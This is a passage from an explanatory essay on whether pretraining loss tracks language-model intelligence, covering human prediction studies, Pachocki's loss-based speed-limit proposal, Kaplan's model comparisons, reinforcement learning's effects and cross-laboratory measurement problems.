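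The more serious limit is that Huang and colleagues tested only pretrained models, before any reinforcement learning or other further training. They did this partly because further training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. They also relied on the belief, common at the time but much less plausible now, that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes little afterwards.

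### People are poor at predicting tokens

Loss looks much less like a measure of intelligence when the comparison includes people. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues ran two experiments for *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In one, people read part of a text from the web and guessed the next token. In the other, they saw two possible tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate a human perplexity. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered customers.

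A model can have lower loss than people without being more intelligent. GPT-3 Ada had lower loss than the people who took part, but they could learn an unfamiliar job or plan a holiday, and Ada could do neither. The same objection applies to Hutter's suggestion that a program understands as much as a person if it restores text equally well.

Practice explains part of the result. Training corrects a model's predictions on billions of tokens, while people rarely have to estimate how likely the next token is. Achieving a low loss also takes a great deal of knowledge that people have no use for, such as how often web pages use "large" instead of "big". Following an argument helps predict only a few tokens, and a reader can lose that advantage by predicting punctuation less accurately.

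A defender of the link between prediction and intelligence could answer that people are good at predicting other things, such as where a ball will land or how a friend will take bad news. Their loss in predicting what they see and hear would then reflect their intelligence. That may be right, but nobody knows how to calculate such a loss, and anyone who gives this answer has to give up the idea that loss on text can rank any two minds. Loss on text could still rank language models, because they all learn the same task in much the same way.

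### Pachocki's case for tracking loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss as a basis for shared limits on how fast companies develop AI. He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. He argued that progress on better compressors is key to understanding the whole course of advances in AI, because he thinks other methods mostly make use of what pretraining produces.

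The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists his practical reasons. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. A sharp fall in loss might give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, so its losses are in nats per token. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904, which is a perplexity of about 2.47, equivalent to choosing among 2.47 equally likely options for each token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, a perplexity of 2.14, and an unreleased model of November 2026 had reached 0.732. The same code would take about 16% less space when compressed with Astra than with GPT-4o, assuming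 that both models divide it into the same tokens.

Most of this improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity over the whole period. This fits Pachocki's view, although almost everything about these models improved over the same years, including their reinforcement learning.

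### Code is not conversation

OpenAI measured these losses on its own source code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used this code because it deliberately keeps it out of the training data, whereas models trained on the whole internet have often seen public test questions or close copies of them.

This is a sound way to avoid rewarding memory, but it limits what we can conclude about dialogue. A program contains no second speaker whose beliefs and mood affect the next word. A model could become much better at code because its developers put more code in the training data, without getting better at predicting how a friend will respond to bad news. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry about OpenAI's chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of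 the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but doesn't rule it out.

Evidence from other companies' models makes the focus on code less worrying. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the losses of models with downloadable weights on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, but losses on individual collections of text sometimes correlated less strongly, so a single collection like OpenAI's is a riskier guide than a broad mixture.

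Loss still can't substitute for a conversational test. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o with the same basic prompt, as one would expect from their losses. But the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its pretraining loss, and that gain was bigger than the difference between the two models.

### Kaplan's paired cases

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, and according to 机器之心 he thinks it reflects a model's ability much better than training compute does. But he objected that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, citing pairs of models whose losses and abilities don't match.

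To measure ability he used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and finds the values that best fit the observed scores. In a common version of the method:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

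The parameter *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. A set of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.

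机器之心 took the figures below from Kaplan's post. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the same index scores for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
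| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models with no visible change in loss. The gain in score for a given fall in loss also varies. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points as loss fell by 0.002, while from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra it rose by 27.4 points as loss fell by 0.141.

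Kaplan picked these cases to make his point, and they come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was changing its reinforcement learning quickly. Among the Claude models of 2026, by contrast, a lower loss usually goes with a higher index. 机器之心 gives both figures for four released models and three unreleased ones, and the correlation across those seven is about −0.95, as strong as in Huang and colleagues' study. Still, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index (175.8 against 177.4).

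Loss can track ability closely for a while within one company. But the relationship may depend on reinforcement learning improving at about the same rate as pretraining, and if that stopped, it would not show up in the loss.

### How reinforcement learning opens the gap

Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts and adjusts the weights to make similar ones more likely. After training on enough problems, the model might be right 60% of the time. Its published pretraining loss is still the same, because researchers measured it before this training. A company can also build several models of very different ability from one pretrained model, which would explain why GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses.

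Models like o1 and o3 also learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text written by others, so it leaves out how well the model uses thousands of its own tokens to try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

Measuring loss after reinforcement learning instead wouldn't help. A model that has learned to give correct answers will assign less probability to the mistakes people make, so its loss on human text may go up as its ability improves. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that could be arbitrarily capable but never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on human text is infinite, because some of that text contains a Z.

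Pachocki's side can answer part of this well, because the model in the invented example could already solve the problem 5% of the time, so reinforcement learning made an existing ability reliable instead of creating one. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. If the pretrained model solved the problem only once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce nothing to reward. Better pretraining can therefore determine which problems reinforcement learning can work on at all.

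But an ability that works 5% of the time is much less useful than one that works 60% of the time, particularly in a long task where every step depends on the one before. If we judge a system's intelligence by what it can do, that improvement has to count as a gain.

OpenAI's choices suggest that such gains can be large. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimates that, contrary to the usual pattern, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model.

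Capability scores and prediction loss have also sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly then, and Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In 2026, loss began to fall about seven times faster, but 机器之心 reports that the research organisation METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. This mismatch is only suggestive, because a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level.

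### How much of the progress is prediction

The most useful estimate of the size of the gap comes from Ivanov, who took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with downloadable weights, and fitted a formula of this kind to their scores on the public index:

index = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The number c, which is how fast scores rise for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among such models were rising by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that pace would remain if loss stopped falling. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

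On this estimate, better prediction and everything else each account for about half of recent progress. The confidence interval for the 52% runs from 35% to 75%, so either could account for much more than the other. The formula uses release date as a proxy for every improvement outside pretraining, including reinforcement learning, better training examples and longer reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what would happen to the strongest models, whose weights aren't public, if their developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into the other improvements.

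The choice of index matters too. Benchmark tasks mostly have checkable answers, which also makes them the easiest to reward in reinforcement learning. The gap between loss and index may therefore overstate how much reinforcement learning adds to general intelligence, which includes doing well at unfamiliar tasks that nobody can score automatically. An index with more such tasks might follow loss more closely, or might follow neither loss nor the current index.

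### Why laboratories' losses don't compare

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that it was a better predictor than GPT-4o, whose loss was 0.904.

The same model might have a loss of 0.3 on a file of repetitive settings and 2.5 on a poem. The figure also depends on the unit, since a loss of 0.9 nats per token is about 0.22 nats per character if tokens average four characters. Even within one company, a new tokenizer, which divides text into tokens differently, can shift the figures. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

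Laboratories could solve most of this by scoring their models on the same text and reporting bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did. The text would have to be new, or secret from every laboratory, and varied enough that none had an advantage from training on more text of the same kind.

Loss would still be easy to manipulate if anything depended on it. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan described, such as changing how the weight adjustments shrink near the end of pretraining, or testing the model on text in a slightly unfamiliar format. These make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and a company would lose almost nothing by using them, because customers don't buy pretraining loss. A company facing a limit on how low its loss could go would therefore have a reason to let its model predict badly.

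### Which abilities appear at which loss

Loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan says. Forecasting the model's specific abilities is much harder. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz).

Average loss doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting, and this can determine whether it succeeds at a task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps in a row, each step is a single token, and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at each step, and samples from its predictions, succeeds 37% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time. The loss on those tokens has fallen by only 0.009 nats, less than half the typical yearly drop for OpenAI's models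 before 2026. If the model had instead become better at predicting programmers' comments, its average loss could have fallen just as much, but it would still fail at the task almost two times in three.

Abilities can also come and go during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracked OLMo3 32B, an open language model, on a test called "answer+1". The model got 81% right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The proposed explanation is that models switch suddenly between internal procedures, some of which copy memorised or nearby patterns while others work out the answer. Both kinds can predict ordinary text about equally well, so a smoothly falling loss gives little indication of which kind the model is using.

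A laboratory that expects its next model to have a much lower loss has good reason to expect higher scores across a wide range of tasks. But to learn whether that model can find a flaw in a proof or keep track of what its user already knows, the laboratory has to test it on those tasks, and test it again after reinforcement learning.
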